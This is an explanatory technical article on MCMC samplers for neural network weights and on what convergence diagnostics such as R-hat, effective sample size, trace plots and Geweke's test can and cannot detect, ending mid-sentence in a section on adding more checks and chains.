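# What MCMC convergence diagnostics can and cannot certify about neural networks

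## What is being sampled when a neural network is studied with MCMC?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for estimating averages over a probability distribution that is too complicated to integrate by hand or sample directly. A program walks at random through the space of possible values, spending more time where the probability is high, and averages some quantity over the places it visits. For a neural network, each point in this space is one complete setting of the network's weights, of which there are often millions. Researchers use these walks to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are and, more recently, to study the internal structure of trained networks. Convergence diagnostics are the usual checks on whether a walk has run long enough. What they can establish depends on which distribution the walk was meant to sample, and that varies between studies.

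### The distribution over weights

Write w for the weights. For an input x, the network assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. Multiply together the probabilities it assigns to the correct outputs of all n training examples and the result is the likelihood, which Chandra and Simmons (2023), in *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC*, describe as a measure of fit to the data. The prior, φ(w), is a probability density over weights chosen before anyone looks at the data, very often a plain Gaussian. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

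posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) × likelihood(w)

The sign ∝ leaves out a constant, the likelihood averaged over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute this constant for a large network, but MCMC methods don't need it. They use only ratios of the density or gradients of its logarithm, and neither depends on the constant.

The training loss L(w) is usually the average of −log p(y | x, w) over the n training examples. This covers cross-entropy and, up to constants, squared error. The likelihood is then exp(−nL(w)), so low loss means high posterior density. Because n multiplies the loss, small differences in loss become large differences in density. With a million examples, a rise of 0.0001 in the average loss divides the density by e¹⁰⁰.

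A tempered posterior softens (or sharpens) this with a number β, the inverse temperature:

tempered posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβL(w))

At β = 0 the distribution is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. As β grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting weights (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Interpretability work commonly sets β = 1/log n, which is about 0.07 for a million examples. At that β, a rise of 0.0001 in loss divides the density by about 1,400.

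Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, added one more term, to keep the samples near a particular trained set of weights w*:

localized posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here ‖w − w*‖² is the squared distance from the trained weights and γ sets the strength of the pull towards them. This is a tempered posterior whose prior is a Gaussian centred on w* with variance 1/γ. The theory behind the method calls for a small ball around w* with a hard edge. The penalty is a convenient substitute that pulls samples back more strongly the further they move from w*. Where the loss rises steeply, it is mainly the loss term that confines the samples. Neural networks also have many directions in which the loss does not change at all. In those directions only the penalty confines the samples, and they spread out with standard deviation 1/√γ.

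### Two reasons to sample

The older use of MCMC on neural networks is prediction. The posterior contains many networks that fit the data about equally well but may disagree on a new input. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, write the Bayesian prediction as an average of p(y | x, w) over the posterior, approximated in practice by averaging over a finite set of sampled weights. Every region of weight space that holds an appreciable share of the posterior should contribute to that average, however far it is from the others. They argue that sampling is now practical at moderate scale, with examples ranging from an image classifier with 11.2 million weights to a language model with 8 billion weights, in which the sampler moved 218 million. To cover separate regions, they recommend running many chains in parallel, each started after ordinary optimization has found a good region, because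 a single long chain explores the posterior very inefficiently.

Interpretability researchers study something narrower: a particular network at its particular weights, rather than all the networks that fit the same data. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, argue for local sampling for this reason and test samplers on models of up to about 100 million weights. They measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), an exponent that describes how fast the volume of low-loss weights near a solution shrinks as the allowed loss falls. According to Levine, researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion parameters.

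The two uses require nearly opposite behaviour from a sampler. A chain that leaves the neighbourhood of w* and settles around another solution is desirable for estimating predictive uncertainty, but it spoils a run meant to measure the geometry at w*.

### From a random walk to an average

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a walker on the corners of a nine-sided polygon. At each step the walker moves one corner clockwise, moves one corner anticlockwise, or stays put, each with probability 1/3. If the walker is equally likely to be at any corner now, the same is true one step later. A distribution that the steps leave unchanged is called a stationary distribution of the chain. MCMC uses steps designed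 so that the stationary distribution is the target, the distribution we want to sample from.

Stationarity alone does not ensure that the chain samples from the target, because the walker starts at a particular corner. The chain has converged when the distribution of its state is close to the target. For the polygon, we can prove that this happens and bound how long it takes. Any corner is within four steps of any other, so after four steps each of the nine corners has probability at least 1/81, and at least one ninth of the total probability is spread evenly. Every further four steps spread at least a ninth of the remainder evenly. After 160 steps, less than one percent of the probability still depends on the starting corner.

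Small changes to the rules can prevent convergence. Suppose the walker always moves clockwise. The even distribution is still stationary, but the starting corner determines every later position, so the chain never converges. Or suppose there are two polygons with no path between them. A walker that starts on the first never reaches the second, yet its record looks just like that of a walker that has explored everything. Regions of low loss separated by regions of high loss are a milder case, because a crossing is possible but may not occur in any feasible run.

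Mixing is the speed at which a chain loses its dependence on the starting point and moves through the whole target. Because the early steps still reflect the start, practitioners discard them, and the discarded stretch is the burn-in. It can be most of the run. In their main experiments Hitchcock and Hoogland took 50,000 steps per chain and threw away the first 90 percent. From the T states that remain one forms the Monte Carlo average of the quantity of interest f:

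f̄ = (1/T) × [f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)]

If the T draws were independent, the typical error of this average would be √(V/T), where V is the variance of f under the target, so reducing the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many draws. Successive states of a chain resemble one another, which usually makes the error larger. If the chain can reach every part of the target and does not cycle, the average converges to the right value as T goes to infinity, but the convergence theorem does not give a finite T at which to stop.

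### The samplers

Most exact samplers use the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The program proposes new weights w′ from the current weights w and computes the ratio of the target density at w′ to the density at w, with a correction if proposing w′ from w is more or less likely than the reverse. It accepts the move with a probability computed from this ratio. If it rejects the move, the chain stays at w and counts w again. When the weights follow the target distribution, this rule makes moves between any two points equally frequent in both directions, so the target is stationary.

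The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, uses the gradient to make its proposals. It takes a step of size ε uphill on the log density and adds Gaussian noise:

w′ = w + (ε/2) ∇log π(w) + √ε × noise

where π is the target. The formula comes from a continuous process, the Langevin diffusion, which has exactly π as its stationary distribution. A computer has to move in finite steps, and finite steps distort the process a little. The accept-or-reject test removes the distortion.

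Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes longer moves than a Langevin chain, which wanders in small steps. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2012) traces the method to a 1987 physics paper and its statistical applications to Neal's own work on neural networks. The program treats the weights as the position of a particle and minus the log density as the height of the ground under it. It gives the particle a random momentum, then simulates its motion for a number of small "leapfrog" steps. Exact motion would keep the total energy, height plus kinetic energy, constant, but the simulation lets it drift slightly, and the program accepts or rejects the endpoint according to the drift. Since the drift is usually small, the chain can travel a long way in one move and still have a good chance of acceptance. Each leapfrog step requires a gradient over the entire dataset.

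That price is what stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, kept the Langevin step, estimated the gradient from a small random batch of data, and dropped the accept-or-reject test, which would itself need the whole dataset. For the localized posterior the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) × [nβ ∇L_B(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε × noise

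where L_B is the average loss on the current batch B and the noise is a fresh standard Gaussian for each weight. It is an ordinary training step with a spring and some noise attached. With a million examples and batches of 500, the settings that Hitchcock and Hoogland used, each step processes one two-thousandth of the data. The saving is less than it seems if one insists on accuracy. Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *The True Cost of SGLD*, found that keeping the bias under control requires steps so small that reaching a given accuracy costs about the same whatever the batch size.

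SGLD deliberately adds noise with variance ε, the step size, to each update. The error in the batch gradient adds unwanted noise with variance proportional to ε², so the injected noise dominates as the step shrinks. Welling and Teh therefore reduce the step size towards zero over the run, and in that limit the samples come from the posterior. But a chain with tiny steps barely moves, so the software package *sgmcmc* (2017) uses a fixed step. Fixed steps leave a permanent bias, which *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) expresses in terms of the step size and the variance of the batch gradient.

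The existing convergence theorems for SGLD may not apply to neural networks, because they limit how fast the gradient can grow far from the origin. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them) with two or more layers violate this limit. They also cite an earlier result that the uncorrected Langevin chain diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. SGLD still recovers useful local measurements in their experiments and in those of Lau and colleagues, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list explaining why as an open problem.

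### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose a run has produced an average f̄ and the researcher wanted some true quantity q. Let π be the target and let π_ε be the distribution that the chain, with its actual step size and batches, would settle into if it ran forever (assuming that it settles at all). Write E for an expected value; for E[f̄] it is taken over the sampler's random numbers, with the starting point held fixed. Then the total error splits exactly:

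f̄ − q = (f̄ − E[f̄]) + (E[f̄] − E[f under π_ε]) + (E[f under π_ε] − E[f under π]) + (E[f under π] − q)

The first bracketed term is sampling variance, the random variation that comes from using a finite set of correlated draws. Another run from the same starting point with new random numbers would give a different value, but the difference shrinks as the runs get longer.

The next error arises when the chain still depends on where it started or has not explored some regions. In theory, longer runs remove this error too, but they may have to be impractically long if the chain must cross a barrier.

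The third bracket contains the bias from the step size and the bias from noisy batch gradients, and running the chain longer reduces neither. The step-size bias appears even with exact gradients. For a one-dimensional Gaussian target of variance σ², the uncorrected Langevin update converges to a Gaussian of variance σ²/(1 − ε/(4σ²)), so a step of ε = 0.4σ² makes the variance 11 percent too large however long the chain runs. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Sommer and Rügamer hold that with sufficiently small steps it usually matters less than a poor start or too few samples, and that a strict accept-or-reject test in high dimensions would reject almost every proposal. Their evidence concerns predictions, though, and a bias that doesn't affect predictions could still change an estimate of the geometry around w*.

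Even a perfect sampler does not guarantee that the target distribution suits the question. If γ is too weak, the localized posterior includes regions of parameter space that have little to do with the trained network; if it is too strong, the samples mostly reflect the localizing term. A programming error that drops the factor n gives a valid but unintended distribution. Levine also notes that the theory motivating this sampling is exact for Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent produced the network, and how closely the two agree is an open question.

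Statisticians built the usual convergence diagnostics to detect chains that have missed regions of the distribution or still depend on their starting points, and to measure sampling variance. These diagnostics include R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and the effective sample size, which converts correlated draws into an equivalent number of independent ones.

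## What do R-hat, effective sample size and trace plots measure?

Convergence diagnostics work on one number at a time. The researcher picks a quantity f that has a single value at any setting of the weights, such as the training loss, one particular weight, or the probability of one label for one test image. Each chain produces a record of f at every step after burn-in, and R-hat, the effective sample size (ESS) and trace plots are ways to examine these records. The results hold only for the chosen f, so a run can appear to have converged when judged by the loss but not when judged by a weight.

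### Variation between chains and within them

Gelman and Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992 for several chains started from different places. Suppose there are M chains with N recorded values each. Let W be the average of the variances within the chains, and let B be the variance of the M chain means around their overall mean f̄:

W = (s₁² + … + s_M²) / M

B = [(f̄₁ − f̄)² + … + (f̄_M − f̄)²] / (M − 1)

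(Many papers use the letter B for N times this quantity.)

As before, V is the variance of f under the target. A slow chain covers only part of the range of f in N steps, so the variance within it tends to fall short of V. Vats and Knudson (2020), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, give the size of the shortfall for chains that already follow the target:

E[W] = (N/(N − 1)) × (V − variance of a chain mean)

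B estimates the variance of a chain mean. Putting B in its place and solving for V gives an estimate that makes up the shortfall, and R-hat compares this estimate with W:

V̂ = ((N − 1)/N) × W + B

R-hat = √(V̂ / W)

If the chains started from points more spread out than the target and have not yet come together, V̂ overestimates the target variance V and W underestimates it. Both approach V as the run gets longer, so R-hat falls towards 1. The formula does not include the target density, so R-hat measures only how well the chains agree with one another, relative to how much each varies.

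Gelman and Rubin took an R-hat of 1.1 to mean that longer runs would add little precision. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues withdrew that interpretation in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019). The chains may all move towards the centre of the distribution in their early steps and then spread out again, so the between-chain variance B can shrink and then grow, and R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before convergence.

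### Splitting, ranking and folding

Chains that drift together have similar means, so B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1 even though no chain has settled. Split R-hat addresses this by treating the two halves of every chain as separate chains. For example, if f has variance 1 around a level that climbs steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 in each of four chains of 1,000 draws, R-hat is about 1.00 without splitting. The first halves have means near −0.25 and the second halves have means near 0.25, so split R-hat is 1.03.

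Another failure comes from heavy tails. If f occasionally takes enormous values, a few draws dominate W, and for a Cauchy distribution the variance is infinite. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 Cauchy draws and moved one of them two units to the right. In 1,000 repetitions split R-hat always stayed well below 1.1. Their remedy is to pool all S draws, rank them from smallest to largest, and replace the draw of rank r by

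z = Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8) / (S − 1/4))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. However extreme the smallest of 4,000 draws may be, its new value is −3.6. After this rank-normalization it also makes no difference whether one monitors a positive quantity or its logarithm.

Neither change helps when the chains have the same centre but different widths, which can happen if one chain is stuck near the middle of the distribution. Split R-hat again missed the problem in a simulation where Vehtari and colleagues gave one chain a third of the variance of the others. They therefore "fold" the draws by replacing each value with its distance from the pooled median, and then rank the distances. A chain that is too narrow has distances that are too small. They recommend computing R-hat on both the original and the folded draws and reporting the larger value.

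These simulations also show how large a fault must be for R-hat to detect it. With a cutoff of 1.01, R-hat detected one chain shifted by a third of a standard deviation, or one whose standard deviation was less than three quarters of the others'. With the older cutoff of 1.1, it detected the shifted chain only when the shift reached a full standard deviation, and the narrow chain only when its standard deviation was less than a quarter of the others'.

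### Effective sample size and Monte Carlo standard error

Correlation between draws adds a covariance for every pair to the variance V/T that independent draws would give. Write ρₜ for the correlation between values of f that are t steps apart in a chain that has reached its stationary distribution. There are T − t such pairs, so

Var(f̄) = (V/T) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − t/T) ρₜ]

with the sum running over t from 1 to T − 1. In a long run the factor 1 − t/T is close to 1 wherever ρₜ is appreciable. Dropping it gives the usual definition:

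ESS = T / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

The variance of the average is then V/ESS, and its square root is the Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE). If the correlation between draws is 0.95 at one step apart, 0.95² at two steps and so on, the denominator in the ESS formula is 39, and 1,000 draws estimate the average about as precisely as 26 independent draws would.

Software has to estimate the correlations from the recorded draws. It cannot add up all the estimates, because the sample autocorrelations in their standard form sum to exactly −1/2 for any record, which would make the denominator in the effective sample size formula zero. The sum has to stop before noise dominates the estimates. Geyer's widely used rule adds the autocorrelations in adjacent pairs and stops when a pair's sum becomes negative. The rule is justified because the true pair sums are always positive in a reversible chain,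 which has the two-way balance of moves that the Metropolis–Hastings rule creates.

SGLD, which skips the accept-or-reject test, has no such guarantee. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, found Geyer's estimators unreliable for irreversible versions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For such samplers they recommend methods that do not assume reversibility, such as batch means. This method cuts the chain into long blocks and estimates the variance of the chain's average from the differences between the block averages.

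Adding up the ESS values of separate chains can be very misleading, because a chain confined to a small region may move around it efficiently. Vehtari and colleagues calculate the autocorrelations relative to V̂, which includes the variation between chains. Disagreement between chains then has the same effect as an autocorrelation that never decays to zero. If the chains are stuck in different modes (separate peaks of the distribution), the ESS is close to the number of modes they have found.

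Even a correct ESS accounts only for the variance of the average. If the chains have not converged, √(V/ESS) can be small while the average is far from the truth. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, therefore advise first checking R-hat to judge whether the burn-in was long enough, and only then using ESS and MCSE to judge whether the chains ran long enough after it.

### Four chains that pass one test and fail the other

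Consider four chains of 1,000 draws with a within-chain variance of 1 and means of 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The overall mean is 0.05. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.05, and dividing by three gives B = 0.0167. Then

V̂ = 0.999 × 1 + 0.0167 = 1.0157

R-hat = √1.0157 ≈ 1.008

which passes a cutoff of 1.01. But 1,000 independent draws would give chain means with a variance of only 0.001. A variance of 0.0167 is what one would expect from chains worth 60 independent draws each, so the total ESS is about 240, and this fails a requirement of 400. The MCSE is about 0.065, which leaves the average uncertain by roughly 0.13 in either direction.

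Vats and Knudson derived the relation between the two numbers. If one estimates the ESS from the chain means, as here, it equals M × W/B. Substituting this into the formula for R-hat gives

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + M/ESS) ≈ √(1 + M/ESS)

With four unsplit chains, an R-hat of 1.01 corresponds to an ESS of 199. A run with an ESS between 199 and 400 therefore meets the R-hat threshold of 1.01 but not the ESS threshold of 400.

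These figures have two possible explanations. The chains may all be exploring the same distribution slowly, with a correlation of about 0.89 from one step to the next, or they may have settled permanently in slightly different places. Longer runs can distinguish the two. If the chains are just slow, B shrinks and the ESS grows in proportion to the number of draws. If they have settled in different places, both stay roughly constant. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend plotting ESS against the number of draws.

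Four chain means are also very little data. If the chains are stationary, a 95 percent interval for the ESS, calculated from these means alone, runs from about 17 to 750. R-hat is noisy for the same reason. Vats and Knudson ran five chains with a known correlation of 0.95 and stopped each run when R-hat fell below 1.0016. Some runs stopped almost immediately, while others took more than 30,000 steps. When they replaced B with an estimate based on batch means, the stopping times clustered near the correct one.

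### The thresholds

For a long time the usual cutoff for R-hat was 1.1. Vats and Knudson sampled 100 papers from 2017 and found that 43 used this cutoff and another 10 used a higher one. By their formula, an R-hat of 1.1 corresponds to about five independent draws per chain.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, R-hat below 1.01 and ESS above 400. Splitting four chains in half gives eight half-chains, so an ESS of 400 is 50 per half-chain. This corresponds to an R-hat of about √(1 + 1/50), or 1.00995, which makes the two requirements nearly equivalent. In practice, a run can still meet one and fail the other, because software estimates ESS from autocorrelations as well as chain means.

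The ESS threshold of 400 comes from experience and simulations. Estimates of variance and autocorrelation need roughly that many effective draws to be stable, so meeting the threshold is a condition for trusting the diagnostics, but it does not show that the average is accurate enough for its purpose. Vats and Knudson calculate the required ESS from the desired accuracy. For a 95 percent interval whose full width is a tenth of the target's standard deviation, the ESS must be at least 1,537, which for four chains means an R-hat of about 1.0013. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Roy, 2019) describes stopping rules that end the run when the confidence interval is narrow enough. These rules require a central limit theorem for the chain, which statisticians have proved for many standard models.

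The ESS also depends on the quantity being estimated. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the ESS for a mean can exceed the number of draws, but the ESS for the variance is unlikely to exceed it at the same time. Software therefore often reports two values, bulk-ESS and tail-ESS. Bulk-ESS describes the centre of the distribution. It is computed from rank-normalized draws, so it does not belong in the formula for the MCSE of a mean. Tail-ESS is the smaller of two ESS values, one for whether each draw of f lies below the 5 percent quantile and one for whether it lies below the 95 percent quantile. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026), a simulation study, follows typical current practice and flags a parameter if R-hat exceeds 1.01 or either ESS is below 400.

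### Trace plots and Geweke's test

A trace plot shows f against the step number, with one line for each chain. Ideally, the lines form a level band of constant width and keep crossing, and no chain stands out. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates two departures from this pattern. In one plot, a chain is still moving from its starting point towards the others, so it needs a longer burn-in. In another, each chain looks settled but at its own level, which a single chain would not show. Slow waves that take up much of the run suggest a low ESS. In a sampler with an accept-or-reject test, flat stretches mean that the sampler is rejecting nearly every proposal.

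Trace plots for a trained network usually show the loss. A chain initialized at the trained weights starts near the minimum loss, so the loss normally rises before it levels off, and the burn-in should cover that rise. A level loss is weak evidence that the weights have stopped drifting, because they can keep moving in directions that leave the loss unchanged.

The lines in trace plots of long chains tend to overlap into a solid block. Vehtari and colleagues print unlabeled traces from a good run and a bad one side by side to show how hard they are to tell apart. They prefer rank plots, which show a histogram of each chain's ranks after all the draws are ranked together. Each histogram should be flat. A chain whose values are too high produces a slope, and one whose values vary too little produces a hump.

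No plot of the draws can show a region that the chains did not visit. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida discuss funnel-shaped distributions, where the narrow neck requires much smaller steps than the wide mouth. A chain that stays in the mouth can have an ordinary-looking trace. Vehtari and colleagues found a related problem in a small model of coaching effects in eight schools. They ran four chains of 400,000 steps, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and ESS did not detect the problem, although the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations away from the value given by a version of the model that is easier to sample. The discarded draws included long stretches where a chain was stuck, but rank plots of the remaining draws still revealed a problem.

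Geweke's test, also from 1992, turns one part of this visual inspection into a number. It compares the mean of the first tenth of a chain with the mean of the last half:

z = (early mean − late mean) / √(SE²_early + SE²_late)

Each standard error (SE) allows for autocorrelation. If the chain is stationary, z is approximately a standard normal variable, and values beyond ±2 suggest drift. About one stationary record in twenty exceeds that limit by chance, so testing thousands of weights can produce many false alarms. The test needs only one chain, but a chain that spends the whole run in the wrong region can easily pass.

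*Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) describes software that reports Geweke's statistic, R-hat, ESS and MCSE. The software monitors both the overall treatment effect and the separate components of the model, because a chain may mix well for an aggregate but poorly for one of its parts.

### Comparing whole distributions

Ranking and folding fix particular failures of R-hat, but others are not hard to construct. Moins and colleagues combine three chains drawn from an exponential distribution with a fourth drawn from a uniform distribution that has the same mean and the same average distance from the median. The two distributions have clearly different shapes, but rank-normalized R-hat stays near 1 with or without folding.

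Their local R-hat applies the original formula to a record of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever f is at most some value x. If Fⱼ(x) is the probability that chain j gives to values up to x, its theoretical value satisfies

R(x)² = 1 + Σ (Fⱼ(x) − Fₖ(x))² / (M × Σ Fⱼ(x)(1 − Fⱼ(x)))

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of chains, and the sum in the denominator runs over single chains. Suppose one chain puts 50 percent of its probability below x and another puts 60 percent there. R(x) is then only 1.005, so a disagreement of 10 percentage points can raise R(x) above 1 by only a few thousandths. The largest value of R(x) over all x equals 1 only if every chain has the same distribution of f.

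The formula also justifies the cutoff of 1.01, which had lacked a justification. Moins and colleagues show that with four converged chains and an ESS of 400 at x, the local R-hat exceeds 1.01 about 4 percent of the time. With an ESS of 100, this false alarm rate rises to 57 percent. They use a higher cutoff for the maximum over all x, 1.02 with four chains and 1.03 with eight half-chains, because the largest of many noisy values is higher by chance alone.

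### Starting points

All the versions of R-hat depend on an assumption that is easy to neglect: the chains must start from points more spread out than the target. Margossian and colleagues make its role precise by splitting the variance of a chain mean, which is the quantity that B estimates, into two parts:

variance of a chain mean = Var[E(mean | start)] + E[Var(mean | start)]

The first term, called the nonstationary variance, measures how much the chain's average still depends on where it began. The second, the persistent variance, is the ordinary noise of a finite run. Only the nonstationary variance is informative about convergence, and only if the starting points differ.

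They work out the consequences for a Gaussian target and an exact Langevin diffusion, ignoring the persistent variance and centring the starting points three standard deviations from the true mean. If the starting points are as spread out as the target, R-hat falls below 1.01 while the average is still 0.42 standard deviations off. For this error to be below 0.1 when R-hat crosses that threshold, the starting points need more than four times the target's spread. If all the chains start at the same point, the nonstationary variance is zero from the outset, so R-hat is below 1.01 while the error is still three standard deviations.

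In an example from Vats and Knudson, the distribution has two equally probable modes, centred at 0 and 10. They started five chains in the mode at 0 with a sampler that took small steps. After 4,100 steps, R-hat had fallen below their strict cutoff of 1.0016, but no chain had reached the mode at 10. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for one class of samplers, R-hat can, with high probability, indicate convergence when the answer is wrong. Widely scattered starting points help, but there must be enough of them. If a tenth of the possible starting points lead to a certain mode, four independent starts all miss it 66 percent of the time, and sixteen all miss it 19 percent of the time.

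Local sampling of a trained network normally violates the assumption of scattered starting points on purpose, by starting every chain at the same trained weights w*. By the decomposition above, comparing these chains cannot show whether they still depend on w*. R-hat can detect noise in the chain means and, if each chain is split, drift shared by all the chains. But a given R-hat value is a considerably weaker check here than it would be for chains with scattered starting points.

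### Many short chains

Modern hardware can run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one, so each can be very short after burn-in. Ordinary R-hat can then stay high even though the chains have converged, because averages over short chains still vary a lot from chain to chain. Even after perfect convergence, R-hat tends to at least √(1 + 1/ESS₁), where ESS₁ is the effective sample size of a single chain. In one of Margossian and colleagues' experiments, 512 converged chains reached the desired accuracy with a single draw each, but R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

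Their nested R-hat groups the chains into superchains. All the chains in a superchain start from the same point but use different random numbers, and the formula compares the means of the superchains. With K chains in each superchain, averaging divides the persistent variance by K and leaves the nonstationary variance as it was. If one takes a single draw from every chain, the persistent part is exactly 1/K of the variance within a superchain, so the cutoff can allow for it:

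nested R-hat ≤ √(1 + 1/K + τ)

Here τ is the tolerated nonstationary variance, on the same relative scale. With 128 chains in each superchain and τ = 0.0001, the cutoff is about 1.004. Margossian and colleagues tested this on six distributions with 16 superchains, or 2,048 chains in all. Where the chains converged, runs that passed had errors close to those expected from converged chains, though sometimes slightly larger. On a distribution with two well-separated modes, nested R-hat stayed high. Running more chains from the same kind of starting point does not shorten the burn-in, because averaging reduces the variance but not the bias from the starting point.

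### Which errors the diagnostics can detect

R-hat, effective sample size and trace plots use only the recorded values of f. Step-size bias distorts every chain in the same way, so the chains agree on the distorted value. They also agree just as well when they all sample the wrong target distribution. A trace plot shows only gross failures, such as a loss that diverges to infinity.

| Diagnostic | Sampling variance | Dependence on the start, or missed regions | Step-size and batch-gradient bias | Wrong target |
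|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat (split, ranked and folded) | Roughly, through its relation to ESS | If chains disagree about f or drift | No | No |
| Local R-hat | Roughly, at each value x | If chains differ anywhere in the distribution of f | No | No |
| Nested R-hat | No, it allows for this variance | If superchains from different starts disagree about f | No | No |
| ESS and MCSE | Yes, once the chains have converged | Only through disagreement or slow drift | No | No |
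| Trace and rank plots | Roughly, as slow waves in a trace | If chains drift, stick or settle at different levels | Only if the chain diverges | No |
| Geweke's test | No | Drift within a chain | No | No |

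## Can passing every diagnostic prove that a chain has converged?

In *MCMC Can See Can't See*, Smola (2026) sampled a ten-dimensional distribution made of an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred 16 units apart. Four MALA chains started near the centre of one Gaussian and took 20,000 steps each. They never left it, so they missed half of the distribution. Across 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat for any coordinate was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858. Every run therefore passed the usual thresholds of R-hat below 1.01 and ESS above 400.

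The averages from these runs are wrong. The two bells are mirror images, so every coordinate has a true mean of 0, but in the bell where the chains started the mean is about 2.53. An ESS of 4,858 gives a standard error of 0.014, so a researcher who trusted the diagnostics would report a mean more than 170 standard errors from the true value. Running somewhat longer would not help, because a chain that moves in small steps has to cross between the bells, and the density halfway is about 40 trillion times lower than at their centres.

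Statisticians have known for decades that a chain can pass every diagnostic without having converged. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, Cowles and Carlin (1996) reviewed 13 diagnostics, compared them on two simple models and concluded that all of them could miss the kind of failure they were designed to detect. Researchers still use them, and Smola cites four papers published in *Nature* and *Science* in 2025 and 2026 that rely on a small set of such checks.

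In the example of the two bells, one more check would have been enough to reveal the failure to converge, since anyone who noticed the symmetry could have compared the estimated mean with 0. It is harder to say whether a longer list of checks would be enough for every chain.

### An error that every check misses

Many diagnostics compare two averages of some function c of the state, as R-hat does between chains and Geweke's test does within one. Smola considers a check that uses more information than either. It compares the exact average of c under the chain's distribution at step t with the exact average under the target. This check is unavailable in practice because the average under the target is usually what the run is meant to estimate.

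A kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, can represent every probability distribution as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. With a suitable kernel, different distributions have different vectors. Let δ be the chain's vector minus the target's, so the chain has converged exactly when δ = 0. Each check corresponds to a direction in this space, and its reading is the component of δ along that direction. Together, m checks cover at most m directions. If δ is nonzero but at right angles to all of them, every check reads zero and passes even though the chain has not converged.

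A vector at right angles to the checks need not come from a real probability distribution, let alone from a chain that somebody might run. The proof fills this gap by constructing a distribution. It takes m + 2 separate regions, each with positive probability under the target, and multiplies the target density in region j by 1 + s·aⱼ. Keeping the total probability at 1 and each of the m checks at its correct value gives m + 1 homogeneous linear equations in the m + 2 unknowns aⱼ. Such a system always has a nonzero solution, and a small enough positive s keeps the density positive.

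For example, suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the checks are the mean and the variance. Two checks require four regions, so we divide the interval into quarters. A distribution that puts 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent of its probability in the successive quarters, spread evenly within each, has exactly the same mean and variance as the target, even though the third quarter has 10 percent of the probability instead of 25. A check on skewness would reveal this error, but with five regions we can construct another error that passes all three checks.

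It remains to find a chain that shows such an error. Call the altered distribution Q and start the chain from it. At each step the chain jumps to a fresh draw from the target with probability ρ and otherwise stays where it is. Its distribution after t steps is

π_t = (1 − ρ)^t Q + [1 − (1 − ρ)^t] π

The error shrinks by the same factor at every step but never changes direction. All m checks therefore return zero from the start, even though the chain has not fully converged at any finite step.

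A trace plot would reveal the problem with this chain, because the line would be flat until the first jump. From then on, the state would be an exact draw from the target. Smola therefore also considers diagnostics that use the whole path, such as autocorrelation estimates. For any sampler with the right stationary distribution, and any finite list of path quantities fixed in advance, some wrong starting distribution gives every quantity the same expected value as in a converged run. The result does not cover quantities that the researcher chooses after looking at the same draws.

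Nonlinear diagnostics can also miss errors if they depend on only finitely many averages. The variance, for instance, depends only on the averages of x and x², so it is correct whenever they are, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong. Checking infinitely many averages may not be enough either. If the target is uniform on a circle, checking the average of cos(jx) for every whole number j would still miss an error in the chain's density proportional to sin x.

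### More checks, more chains and longer runs

Adding checks does reduce the largest error that can stay hidden, provided one assumes something about the error beforehand. Suppose that little of it lies in directions along which the target hardly varies. Smola shows that the m best checks then leave a hidden error of at most

R × λ^r

where λ is the target's variance along the best direction not yet checked, and R and r describe the assumed size and smoothness of the error. In Smola's synthetic example on a circle, this bound falls roughly as 1/m, so ten times as many checks leave about a tenth of the error.

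The theory also supports the folklore that one should monitor the directions in which the chain mixes most slowly. Late in a run, most of the remaining error lies in those directions, so checks on them are close to the best possible. Pilot runs can be used to estimate these directions. On one regression dataset, making the pilots four times as long reduced the angle between the estimated slow directions and the true ones from 56 to 5 degrees. But pilots that stay in one region cannot show how slowly a chain moves to another. In the example with two bells, the slowest direction is the line joining them, and the chains never travelled along it.

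More chains help only if they disagree. If each chain has its own error vector, then

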